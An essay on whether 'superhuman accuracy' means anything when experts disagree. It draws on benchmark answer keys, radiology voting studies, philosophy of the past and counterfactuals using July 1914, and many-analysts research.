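# Whether superhuman accuracy is well defined where experts dispute the facts

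## What is superhuman accuracy, and what does an answer key do?

Superhuman accuracy means answering a specified class of questions more accurately than a specified group of people. AI researchers call a system "superhuman" when it scores higher than people on the same test. Chess programs earned the label by beating champions. Programs that classify images, answer reading-comprehension questions or take exams have earned it, or had it claimed for them, by matching the answer key more often than people did.

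Those listed answers are the answer key, the set of answers that a test's scorers treat as correct. In arithmetic, nobody argues about the key. But many questions in history, policy analysis and unsettled science are disputed, meaning that qualified experts who know the evidence give incompatible answers. These questions have no agreed key. Whether "more accurate than the experts" means anything for them depends on what accuracy is and how much of it a key measures.

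### Measuring accuracy

Accuracy is closeness to the truth, measured by a stated scoring rule. For yes/no questions, the usual rule is the share of correct answers. For numerical estimates, the rule measures distance from the true value, and the choice of distance measure can change how estimates rank. Suppose a medieval city had 100,000 inhabitants, and two historians estimated 50,000 and 200,000. The lower estimate has half the absolute error of the higher one, but they tie by ratio because each is off by a factor of two.

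A common rule for scoring probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%.

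A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the claims come true. For example, about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability come true. Calibration is a weaker standard than accuracy. A forecaster who answers "50%" to every question is perfectly calibrated if half the answers are yes, but those forecasts don't help anyone tell which claims are true. Measuring calibration requires an answer key, as the Brier score does, because someone has to count which claims came true.

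### Better than which humans?

The expert baseline (what the system is compared with) can be the average expert, the best expert, or the experts' pooled answer. A system can beat one of these and lose to another.

In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on a large hospital collection of chest X-rays and compared it with three radiologists on 500 test cases. The answer key was the majority vote of five other radiologists. On three findings (an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs, and fluid around the lungs), the network did better than each of the three radiologists but not better than their majority vote. On a fourth, partial lung collapse, all three radiologists beat it. So on three findings the network was "superhuman" compared with the best of the three individuals, but not compared with their majority vote. The evidence for the first comparison is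 also weak, because the team ran no significance test and the best of three radiologists is some way below the best radiologist in the field.

In chess, the comparison was with Garry Kasparov. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) argue in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that tests of natural-language understanding have set a much lower bar. On SuperGLUE, a suite of ten such tests, the best systems had passed the human baseline on six. But the makers calculated the baseline for one test by averaging individual annotators' scores, and for most of the others by taking a majority vote of several people. On most of the tests, the humans answered only 100 questions while the systems answered the full set, and one group of crowdworkers earned $3.60 an hour. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI model evaluations, developers should now state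 how many people made up the baseline, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited, and justify any unusual summary measure.

### Where answer keys come from

An answer key can come from a proof, the result of a game, a later event (as with forecasts), a measurement, or a vote among experts. A vote can show that a dissenting expert was outnumbered, but it doesn't show that she was wrong, the way a proof or a measurement would.

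To mark this difference, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, use the term "oracle accuracy" for agreement with the true answer, as opposed to agreement with the pooled answers of human annotators. Deciding who won a game of Go requires no annotators, but when classifying images or the mood of a sentence, the true label is often unavailable, so the pooled human label takes its place. Xu and colleagues complain that many benchmarks treat the two labels as the same.

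Some keys are humbler than a vote. Often one specialist writes both the question and the answer. For most of the CheXpert images a program extracted the labels from written radiology reports. When two radiologists looked at a sample of 120 images from CheXpert and a similar public dataset, each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels, as *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports. (Those are the automatic labels, which are separate from the five-radiologist vote on the test cases.)

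### When the key is a vote

Suppose three experts answer yes/no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one expert's error doesn't change the chance of another's. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, more often than any one expert.

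If that majority is used as the key, a system that is always right scores 89.6%, because it disagrees with the key whenever the majority is wrong, while a system that copies the majority scores 100%.

| Who answers | Right about the truth | Score against the majority key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A system that is always right | 100% | 89.6% |
| A system that copies the majority | 89.6% | 100% |
| One of the three experts | 80% | 84% |
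| A fourth, independent expert | 80% | 73.8% |

The better system ranks second, and the 10.4% of marks it loses look exactly like mistakes. Experts on and off the panel are equally good, but a panel member scores about ten points higher because they voted on the answer key.

How much errors in the key distort scores depends on whether a system shares the panel's mistakes. If a system is right with probability *a*, the key is right with probability *k*, and their errors are independent, the expected score is *ak* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*). With *k* at 0.896, each extra point of real accuracy adds about 0.8 points to the score, so gaps between systems shrink a little but their ranking stays the same. As *k* falls toward 0.5, the expected score approaches 50% whatever the real accuracy. Independence is hard to assume, though, for systems that learn from human labels.

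Copying the crowd has an advantage outside toy examples too. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of judging the quality of scientific figures, two human raters came within a point of each other 71.5% of the time, while the best AI agent came within a point of the raters' average 93.4% of the time. An average is easier to match than one person's rating, and the paper warns against reading the result as superhuman.

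Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, tested for the other effect, the loss of contrast when the key is uncertain. They reused the 500 CheXpert test cases and kept the majority vote of the five radiologists as the key. They turned each of nine findings into a yes/no question and scored the three further radiologists and four models (three versions of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.1). Then they sorted the cases by how the five had voted.

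The prediction treats an expert as a weighted coin. If three of five radiologists back the majority answer, another radiologist should match it about 60% of the time, and her chance of matching it on at least 80 of 100 such cases is below two in 100,000. The three outside radiologists came close to the prediction, matching the key on 63% of the 3–2 cases and 95% of the unanimous ones.

The models' results are clearest for support devices, the tubes, wires and pacemakers visible on an X-ray:

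| Vote of the five | Cases | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The models trailed the radiologists by 26 points on cases where the five agreed, but by only 5 to 7 points where they split. The models scored slightly higher than the radiologists on the split cases by F1, which combines the share of a reader's positive calls that are correct with the share of positive cases the reader catches. Comparisons between models were also less reliable on split cases. The older Gemini 2.5 looked at least as good as Gemini 3 on 3–2 cases, but Gemini 3 did better on unanimous ones.

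Some numbers in the paper are less reliable than this. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 trails the radiologists by 2 points of F1 over all 500 cases and by 35 on the 162 unanimous ones. But only about six of those unanimous cases were positive, and the gap in plain accuracy grows only from 6 points to 7. The general finding that high disagreement hides the difference between strong and weak performers still holds.

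Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement and giving most weight to cases where agreement is high. This helps catch a weak system that passes as an expert, but it doesn't help identify a system that is better than the experts where they disagree, because those cases get less weight. Suppose five independent experts, each right 80% of the time, split 3–2. The majority is then right only 80% of the time, because two votes on each side cancel out and leave one expert's opinion. A perfect reader scored against the majority would be marked wrong on a fifth of these cases.

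### Repairing the key

People can try to fix a wrong answer key. In the most careful attempt here, *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. The researchers mixed in 143 claims whose status they already knew, without identifying them to the specialists. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of these 143 claims correctly. An AI agent then checked the same claims. Wherever it disagreed with the current key, it had to submit evidence, which the specialist could accept or reject. After three rounds with progressively stronger agents, the key was right on 90.9% of the 143. The specialists did not simply defer to the agents. In a breakdown of their decisions, a correct agent set them right on 22.4% of the 143 claims, and a wrong agent misled them on 2.8%.

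Of the 143 hidden claims, the researchers had deliberately made 120 false, so a checker who rejected everything would have scored about 84%. The 60.8% mostly measures how readily specialists accept plausible false sentences. The researchers also used the revised key to score the agent that had helped revise it. Huang and colleagues recognize that a key could drift toward its challengers' habits, and they plan a fresh expert review whenever revisions exceed 5% of the verdicts. The larger limit is that a planted error has a known answer because somebody planted it. The agents check claims against the existing literature, and Huang and colleagues concede that a conflicted literature would call for new experiments, which these agents cannot run.

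Other audits start from questions that the models fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a review of statistics-exam questions on which at most one model had matched the answer key, and two of the keyed answers were wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) also identifies ambiguous questions and faulty grading (a grader that accepts "4" may reject "4.00"). Mathematics questions need checking too. Contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) sometimes found their own mistakes while writing out a solution, and many revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after reading the models' replies. These checks are worthwhile, but an audit that starts from failures will miss errors in the key when the models give the same wrong answer.

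By late 2026 this matters in practice, because AI systems have matched or passed experts on many of the tests that have answer keys. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that leading physics benchmarks are close to saturation, meaning that scores have almost no room to improve. On 202 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written problems, graders had rejected 98 answers. The audit traced 86 of these rejections to the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. In a separate set of 50 questions in condensed matter theory, 30 had errors. When so few of the apparent failures are the system's own mistakes, another exam of the same kind won't reveal much about it. The natural next step is to ask it questions that have no answer key, such as why an empire fell or whether a policy worked.

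Auditing an answer key cannot settle questions whose answers experts dispute. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a systematic revision of Humanity's Last Exam, still ends with a set of disputed items, even though the exam's question writers believed that each question had one right answer.

When five radiologists split 3–2 over whether the heart on a single X-ray is enlarged, a better scan might settle the matter. The question is then determinate, meaning that it has a correct answer whether or not anyone can find it, and either two or three of the radiologists are wrong. But the heart may instead be a borderline case of "enlarged", which no scan could resolve. The vote looks the same either way. It's easy to confuse whether a disputed question has a correct answer with whether anyone can tell who is nearer to it. No system can be more accurate than anybody on a question that has no correct answer. If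 there is a correct answer but nobody can check it, a system might already be more accurate than every living expert and still score no better than they do.

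## Does a disputed question have a correct answer?

Whether a disputed question has a correct answer depends on what the dispute is about. Experts may disagree about a fact that nobody can still check, about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, about what a word covers, or about values. The argument over responsibility for the First World War involves all four.

On 28 June 1914 a Serbian nationalist killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. Austria-Hungary's leaders wanted to strike at Serbia, but Serbia's ally Russia might then attack them, so they asked whether Germany would support them. Germany promised that it would, and historians call this promise the "blank cheque". Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month after the assassination, and by early August most of Europe's great powers were fighting. When did Germany make its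 promise? Would war have come without it? Was Germany the main cause of the war? Was Germany to blame?

### Facts that nobody can check

The date looks like the easiest of these. In a telegram published as *The "Blank Check"*, the Austro-Hungarian ambassador in Berlin, Szögyény-Marich (1914), described a lunch with Kaiser Wilhelm II on 5 July. At first the Kaiser wouldn't give a definite answer before consulting his chancellor. After lunch he authorised the ambassador to report that Vienna could count on Germany's full support, adding that he had no doubt the chancellor would agree. In *Telegram to the German Ambassador at Vienna*, the chancellor, Bethmann-Hollweg (1914), wrote on 6 July that he had replied to Szögyény-Marich "today" on the Kaiser's behalf. But in *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary*, the historian William Mulligan (2015) dates the chancellor's assurance to 5 July.

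If "Berlin's assurance" means the Kaiser's promise, the date is 5 July. If it means the chancellor's formal reply, the date is 6 July by the chancellor's own account, and Mulligan's date seems to be a day early. Szögyény-Marich also ended his telegram of 5 July by saying that he would see the chancellor the next day. Once the phrase is clearly defined, the question has one correct answer, and responses can be checked against the telegrams.

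The telegrams might not have survived, though, and they don't cover everything. Their only account of the lunch comes from the ambassador, Szögyény-Marich, whose government wanted a firm promise. He may have reported "full support" when the Kaiser said something weaker. Most people would say that the Kaiser either said those words or didn't. Philosophers call this view realism about the past. It holds that past events are what they were, whether or not any evidence of them remains. For a realist, a historian who guesses the Kaiser's words correctly is more accurate than one who guesses wrongly, even if nobody can ever tell which one that is.

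The British philosopher Michael Dummett challenged realism in a 1969 article, "The Reality of the Past". *A guide to reading "The Reality of the Past"*, written for students, explains that he starts from the idea that understanding a statement is a practical skill. People show that they understand "that's a bird" by agreeing when they see a bird and objecting when the speaker is pointing at a dog. If they have no evidence either way, they withhold judgement. Nothing in this behaviour shows that they grasp a kind of truth that goes beyond all evidence. So an anti-realist concludes that a statement about the past can be true only because of evidence that exists now.

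The guide illustrates this with the two princes who died in the Tower of London in the fifteenth century. The main suspects are Richard III and Henry, Earl of Richmond, and the surviving evidence doesn't show which of them was responsible. Suppose only two histories fit that evidence, one in which Richard killed the princes and one in which Henry did. Someone killed them in both histories, so an anti-realist accepts that as true. But "Richard killed them" holds in only one, so the anti-realist considers it neither true nor false. On this view, there is no truth about which suspect killed them, so a historian who accuses Richard is no closer to the truth than one who accuses Henry.

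Realists object that we learn the past tense by learning how statements made at different times are connected. *The reality of the past* (2023), a lecture handout on Dummett's article, calls these connections "truth-value links". If "the Kaiser is at lunch" is true on 5 July 1914, then "the Kaiser was at lunch a year ago" is true on 5 July 1915, even if no witnesses or records survive. Dummett's anti-realist accepts the links but applies them only from the present. We can see what is happening today, so we can say that matching past-tense statements made tomorrow will be true. But we know about 1914 only from surviving evidence. Where there is none, we can't assert that "the Kaiser is at lunch" was true then, so we can't apply the link.

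This reply is consistent, but Dummett himself disliked its implication that an event disappears from reality once every trace of it has gone, as Luca Moretti explains in *Dummett and the Problem of the Vanishing Past*. Dummett later proposed that a statement about an observable event is true if an observer in the right place at the right time would have observed it. Moretti argues that the past still vanishes on this view. Suppose someone comes home to find the parrot dead and its feathers in the cat's claws. This justifies the claim that an observer would have seen the cat kill the parrot. Once the owner has cleaned up and everyone has forgotten, nothing justifies that claim, and Dummett refused to assume that there is always a definite truth about what an absent observer would have seen. An all-knowing observer would solve the problem, but Moretti doubts that Dummett would have accepted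 one, because Dummett based his account of truth on what creatures with limited abilities can justify.

Anti-realism has a strange consequence for accuracy. If a historian in 1920 correctly described the Kaiser's words, and a fire later destroyed all the evidence, an anti-realist could no longer say that the historian had been right. It is easier to believe that the fire destroyed only our means of checking whether the historian was right.

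The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce offered a view between these two in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). He defined truth as "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". Scientists who measure the speed of light by different methods may get different results at first, but the results converge as the methods improve. Most experts today can still be wrong under this definition. Peirce allowed that everyone might accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts, but this wouldn't change which opinion proper investigation would lead to.

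Peirce also raised the obvious objection to his view, that people have forgotten some small facts of history forever. He replied that we can't assume a clear question would stay unanswered if people investigated it far enough. He pointed out that a few years earlier, people wouldn't have expected to learn what distant stars are made of. The comparison doesn't quite work, because stars keep sending out light, unlike a lunchtime conversation. Peirce offers a hope that evidence of the Kaiser's exact words will turn up. But on his view, as on the realist's, historians who can't yet settle a question may still be nearer to or further from the answer.

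Historians argue less about the Kaiser's words than about his government's intentions. According to Mulligan, some read the blank cheque as an attempt to turn a regional crisis into a European war, and others as an attempt to keep the war in the Balkans. For a realist, there is a definite fact about what Bethmann-Hollweg expected on 5 July. But people can have mixed intentions. If he wanted a local war and was willing to accept a larger one, neither reading is simply correct, and a historian who describes the mixture is more accurate than one who picks a side.

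### What would have happened

Historians have evidence on whether war would have come without Berlin's assurance. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, describes how little Vienna knew of Berlin's attitude before Vienna's envoy, Count Hoyos, brought the request for support. Mulligan considers the promise vital in strengthening the Austro-Hungarian leaders' resolve. But Germany didn't refuse, so no document records Vienna's reaction to a refusal.

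Peirce thought that what would have happened in circumstances that never arose is "not a question of fact". He imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it, and claimed that calling it soft would be an awkward way of speaking but not false. This view is hard to accept about diamonds, and it also undermines his answer about forgotten history, which depends on what investigators *would* find if they carried on long enough. Dummett's later account similarly depends on what an observer *would* have seen. So even the truth of some ordinary statements about the past may depend on whether counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if things had been different, can be true.

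Most philosophers think claims about what would have happened can be true. On the standard account, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, "if Berlin had refused, war would have come" is true if war comes in the possible worlds most like ours in which Berlin refuses. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* explains that Stalnaker and Lewis disagreed about whether worlds can tie for closest to ours. Stalnaker held that they can't, so one world is always the closest. For any supposition, then, either "C would have happened" or "C would not have happened" is true, a principle called conditional excluded middle. Lewis allowed ties and rejected the principle.

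Lewis considered whether the French composer Bizet would have been Italian if he and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots. They could both have been Italian or both French, and neither change seems smaller. As Hannikainen recounts, Lewis denied both the claim that Bizet would have been Italian and the claim that he would not have been. Stalnaker's approach leaves it unsettled which possible world is closest to the actual one, so each claim is neither true nor false, although it is still true that Bizet either would or would not have been Italian.

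In the case of July 1914, suppose the closest worlds in which Berlin refuses include some where a European war breaks out and some where it doesn't. One historian says that war would have come, and another says that it wouldn't have. Both are wrong on Lewis's account, and neither is right or wrong on Stalnaker's, so on either account neither historian is more accurate than the other.

Timothy Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, sides with Lewis in defending the principle that every such claim is either true or false. He argues that denying "war would have come" doesn't commit anyone to "war would not have come", since someone can deny both and think that things could have gone either way. In the case just described, a historian who said so would be more accurate than the other two.

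Many counterfactuals don't involve ties. If the Kaiser had served a different dessert at lunch on 5 July, war would still have come. We can see that this is true even though we can't rerun the lunch and have no record of the alternative.

Alan Hájek doubts even this. His draft paper *Most Counterfactuals are False* argues that nearly all everyday claims about what "would" have happened are false. A 2007 blog post with the same title lays out the argument. "If Berlin had refused, war might not have come" contradicts "if Berlin had refused, war would have come", and any chance of peace after a refusal, however small, makes the first claim true and the second false. The same goes for the dessert, because there was some tiny chance that a different dessert would have poisoned the Kaiser.

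Matthew Mandelkern (2018), in *Talking About Worlds*, disputes the first step by considering how confident people are in such claims. Take a fair coin that nobody tossed. Most people would be 50% confident that it would have landed heads, and certain that it might not have. If these claims contradicted each other, anyone certain of the second should have zero confidence in the first. Mandelkern concludes that they don't. Stalnaker had already suggested how both could be true, by taking "might" to express what the speaker can't rule out. On that reading, "war might not have come" means only that, for all we know, it wouldn't have.

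Nothing about the untossed coin or the laws of physics favours heads, so it is unclear what could make it true that the coin would have landed heads. Some philosophers answer that there are basic facts about what would have happened, which nothing else explains. Hájek rejects such facts in *Contra counterfactism*. If they exist, the historian's question "would war have come?" has a correct answer even when the chances were balanced, though nobody could ever check it. If they don't, historians who give a flat yes or no in such cases are asserting a fact that doesn't exist.

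Using probabilities avoids much of the problem. Hannes Leitgeb (2012) defends a theory on which a counterfactual can be true despite a few exceptions if the outcome is likely enough. Historians can also state a probability, such as by saying that a refusal would have left a 30% chance of a European war. Hájek's argument doesn't apply to that claim. If the real chance was 40%, a historian who says 30% is more accurate than one who says 80%.

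This assumes that there was a real chance. The Kaiser could have refused angrily or politely, with or without a warning to Vienna, and the chance of war depends on how likely each of these refusals was. It also depends on what else we hold fixed. Would it be the same Kaiser, who had just said that he would regret it if Vienna missed such a favourable moment? In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, Hájek objects to both "most" and "similar" in the standard account, and this example shows why "similar" is a difficult word. Until someone says which features of July 1914 must stay the same, historians may be estimating different chances. (Whether anyone can score such estimates is a separate problem, since a refusal that never happened has no outcome.)

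### What the words cover

Two historians could disagree on the third question, whether Germany was the *main cause*, even if they agreed about everything that happened and everything that would have happened if events had gone differently. Both might accept that Austria-Hungary would have held back without Germany's promise, and that the war would have stayed in the Balkans if Russia hadn't mobilised its army. One might still call Germany the main cause because its promise came first, while the other names Russia because its mobilisation turned a local war into a European one.

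In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers proposes testing such cases by banning the disputed term and checking whether the two sides still disagree about anything that would help settle the original dispute. If they don't, the dispute is verbal. With "main cause" banned, these two historians have nothing left to disagree about, so their question has no correct answer and neither of them is more accurate. But if one of them still claimed that Vienna would have attacked Serbia anyway, and the other denied it, they would have a real disagreement that the phrase "main cause" had obscured.

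The word "main" adds another difficulty. If a European war needed both the promise and the mobilisation, asking which contributed more is like asking whether a field's length or its width contributes more to its area.

Chalmers's test can fail when people have only synonyms for the banned word. If someone bans "cause" and the historians switch to "made it happen", they have only renamed the idea. Chalmers accepts this and treats the test as a rule of thumb. He thinks some concepts may be so basic that people can't restate a dispute about them in simpler terms, and such a dispute may be real even though it fails the test.

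Words can also matter for practical reasons, as Chalmers acknowledges. Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles made Germany accept responsibility for the losses the war had caused, and the Allies tied reparations to it, so whether "responsibility" was the right word had consequences for millions of people. Daniel Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, points out that when we diagnose a dispute as merely verbal, we should declare it over, which is a strong conclusion when people have good reasons to fight over the word.

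Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that some disputes over words are both endless and worth having. People who disagree about whether an artist painted a picture in oils or in tempera agree on what those terms mean, but people who disagree about whether it is a "work of art" don't agree on what that term means. Gallie argued that a concept of this second kind expresses approval or disapproval and has several parts, which people can reasonably weigh differently. "Responsibility for a war" fits this description fairly well, because one historian may give more weight to who made the first threat and another to who passed up the last chance of peace.

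On Gallie's account, the two historians can apply different standards and still be talking about the same thing. He argued that people who share an essentially contested concept also share an exemplar, an original example whose authority they all accept and which each side claims to follow best. The shared exemplar distinguishes such a concept from a confusion in which people use one word for unrelated ideas. For responsibility, Germany's invasion of Poland in 1939 might serve as the exemplar. It isn't clear that this example is enough for Gallie's argument, because historians can agree completely about 1939 and still not know how to extend the verdict to 1914.

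A second objection, which the encyclopedia article *Essentially contested concept* attributes to Clarke, is that calling a concept "contested" describes the contest rather than the concept. Geologists argued for decades over whether continents move, but the concept of a continent wasn't the problem. So the length of the argument over 1914 can't show that the question has no correct answer. Someone who claims it has none would have to identify competing standards and explain why nothing favours one over the others.

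Even if a disputed question has no single correct answer, some answers to it are wrong. No reasonable reading of "main cause" makes Belgium the main cause of the First World War. A system that rejects this claim is more accurate than a historian who accepts it, even if the choice between Germany and Russia has no correct answer. Similarly, a clearly normal heart on an X-ray has a correct label even if a borderline one doesn't.

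### Facts mixed with values

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova coined the term "mixed claim" for an empirical generalisation that includes a concept defined partly by a value judgement. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is a mixed claim because researchers can't test it without deciding what counts as a person's life going well.

Alexandrova's *Value-Added Science*, published by LSE, lists three other ways values enter science. Scientists may use values to choose between theories when the facts aren't enough, to decide how much evidence to demand, and to pick topics that matter to more people. Two scientists could differ in all of these ways and still mean the same thing by the claim they are testing, whereas in a mixed claim the value judgement is part of the meaning.

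"Germany was to blame" has the same structure as a generalisation, although it is about one event. Part of it is factual. Mulligan writes that German leaders believed Russia wasn't ready for a general war, and that they expected a quick strike on Serbia to be over before the other powers could react. Bethmann-Hollweg considered the risk of a European war and thought that, if one had to come, 1914 would be better than a few years later. On 5 July the leaders didn't think such a war was probable. Historians can be more or less accurate about each of these points.

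Suppose two historians accept all of this. One says that it was wrong to risk a catastrophe for a victory in the Balkans. The other says that every great power took such risks and that Germany was unlucky. Finding another telegram wouldn't settle their disagreement. Some philosophers believe that there are moral facts, in which case one of these historians may be nearer the truth. Other philosophers deny that there are moral facts, so it is disputed whether "more accurate" means anything for this part of the question.

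One remedy is to split the claim. Historians would report what German leaders knew and did, add that this was blameworthy *by a stated standard*, and leave readers to choose the standard. The conditional statement would be true or false in the ordinary way. Alexandrova opposes removing mixed claims from science and wants principles for using them properly. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, she responds to the worry about objectivity by arguing that researchers can make and justify the value judgements they need without finding the one true theory of well-being. In her view, their work is legitimate if they make these judgements openly, include the people affected and pay attention to conflicts of values.

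Her proposal may well produce better science, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because two groups could both follow the procedure fairly and reach opposite verdicts. If a system and a panel of historians disagree about whether Germany was to blame, a fair procedure can show that both judged responsibly, but not which is more accurate unless they first agree on a standard of blame.

### Making the question precise

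People can often turn a question without a correct answer into one that has an answer by saying exactly what they mean. Each of the four questions about 1914 has a more precise version:

| Disputed question | A precise version | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When did Berlin assure Vienna? | On what date did Bethmann-Hollweg give his formal reply? | The Kaiser's earlier promise |
| Would war have come without the assurance? | If he had refused on 6 July, how likely was a war between Germany and Russia by the end of 1914? | Other ways of withholding support, and other wars |
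| Was Germany the main cause? | Would a German refusal have lowered that probability more than a Russian promise not to mobilise? | Causes further back, such as the alliances |
| Was Germany to blame? | Did German leaders knowingly accept a risk of European war? | Whether accepting it was wrong |

The first rewrite loses very little, since historians who argued about the date would probably be satisfied with two dates, one for the Kaiser and one for the chancellor. The last rewrite loses nearly everything people were arguing about. On Mulligan's account, the answer to the precise version is yes, at least for Bethmann-Hollweg, but someone who thinks Germany did nothing worse than its rivals can accept that answer without changing their mind.

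Between these extremes, whoever writes the precise question can influence which side wins. A historian could support the view that Germany was the main cause by comparing a German refusal with a short delay in Russia's mobilisation. Another could support the opposite view by comparing a short German delay with a Russian promise to stay out altogether. Both comparisons might have correct answers that point in opposite directions. A system that estimated both probabilities better than any historian would have superhuman accuracy on those two questions. But it wouldn't have settled which country was the main cause, because the historians never agreed that either comparison was what they meant.

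A better approach is to write several precise versions of the question and ask historians on both sides which they accept as fair. If Germany ranks first on every accepted version, it is reasonable to say that Germany was the main cause and that anyone who names Russia is wrong. If Germany ranks first on some and Russia on others, the original question has no single correct answer, and someone who explains how the answer depends on the version is more accurate than someone who confidently names one country.

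## Why do experts with the same evidence disagree?

Experts with the same evidence can disagree because some make mistakes, because they interpret the question differently, or because they start from different methods and beliefs. These causes are hard to separate among historians arguing about 1914, who have often read different documents as well. Researchers in other fields have removed this difference in evidence by giving many teams of experts the same data set and question, then comparing their answers.

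### One data set, many answers

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the referees they had met during their careers. Two people had rated the players' skin tone from photographs. The organisers expressed each team's result as an odds ratio, the odds of a red card for players with the darkest skin divided by the odds for players with the lightest. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

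The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant excess of red cards for darker-skinned players, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. Nine teams didn't, and no team found a significant difference in the other direction.

The 20–9 split makes the teams look further apart than they were. Two teams estimated 1.28, but only one result was significant, because the other team's margin of error was wider. The two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, were very imprecise, and the margin of error for 2.93 ran from 0.11 to 79. The other estimates range from 0.89 to 1.71.

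Brain researchers have also disagreed about the same data. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. The teams had up to 100 days to judge nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams analysed the scans the same way. On one hypothesis 84% of the teams reported a significant result, on three about 6% did, and on the other five between 21% and 37% did. On the average hypothesis, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, and the maximum possible is 50%.

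In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They disagreed even about the direction of the effect.

In finance, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) called this kind of spread "nonstandard error" in *Nonstandard Errors*. It measures how much an estimate varies between teams that analyse the same sample, whereas a standard error measures how much the estimate would vary if researchers drew a new sample. Menkveld and colleagues had 164 teams test six hypotheses about how well a financial market works, and the two kinds of error were about the same size, according to Gao and Xiao (2026) in *When AI Analysts Disagree*. If the two are equal and independent, the full uncertainty is about 1.4 (√2) times the standard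 error that a single team reports.

*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 146 teams did the same task three times, to find out which decisions cause the spread in estimates. The teams estimated the effect of DACA, a US programme that lets some immigrants who arrived as children work legally, on full-time employment among the people eligible for it. When teams chose their own methods, the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the estimates) was 3.1 percentage points. It rose to 4.0 when the organisers prescribed a research design, largely because teams didn't follow the design exactly. It fell to 2.4 when the teams also received data the organisers had already cleaned. Cleaning involves decisions such as whom to leave out and how to treat missing answers, and readers of a published article rarely see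 all of them.

### Mistakes

Some of this disagreement comes from errors that the experts would correct if someone pointed them out. For two of the hypotheses in the brain-imaging study, seven teams produced maps that ran opposite to most other teams' maps. Four of the seven had failed to separate the brain's response to a larger possible gain from its general response to the task.

Pooling results can cancel mistakes that differ from team to team. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the teams' statistical maps, the combined maps supported four of the nine hypotheses. A majority of the teams had endorsed only one of those four, so voting and combining the maps gave different answers on the other three. If the majority vote were the answer key, a system that followed the combined maps would be marked wrong on those three.

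Pooling results from more teams doesn't remove errors that every team inherits from the data. In the red-card study, all 29 teams used data in which more than a fifth of the players had no photograph, and many of those were new to the top divisions. The data also gave each player's club and league only at the time of collection, although many players had moved during their careers.

It is also hard to tell how much of a spread is random. Breznau and colleagues recorded every decision they could identify in the teams' work, but more than 95% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained. Some of that variation probably comes from carelessness, but some may come from deliberate choices that nobody recorded.

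When experts disagree because some of them made mistakes, a system can be more accurate than they are by making fewer. People can often check for mistakes without knowing the right answer, by rerunning the code and seeing whether the statistical model matches the hypothesis. But the system should have to beat the experts' pooled answer, because combining the teams' answers might do as well as a system that only beats a typical team.

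### Different readings of the question

Engzell (2023) objects in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the immigration study tested several hypotheses as if they were one. The data included two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy (jobs, healthcare, pensions, unemployment, redistribution and housing). If immigration reduced support for unemployment benefits but increased support for public healthcare, two teams could report opposite effects and both be right.

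In their *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke agree that researchers should specify hypotheses carefully. But they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that look suitable for testing it, rather than find the best test of this particular hypothesis. This is a fair defence, but it means the spread partly measures how vague the hypothesis was.

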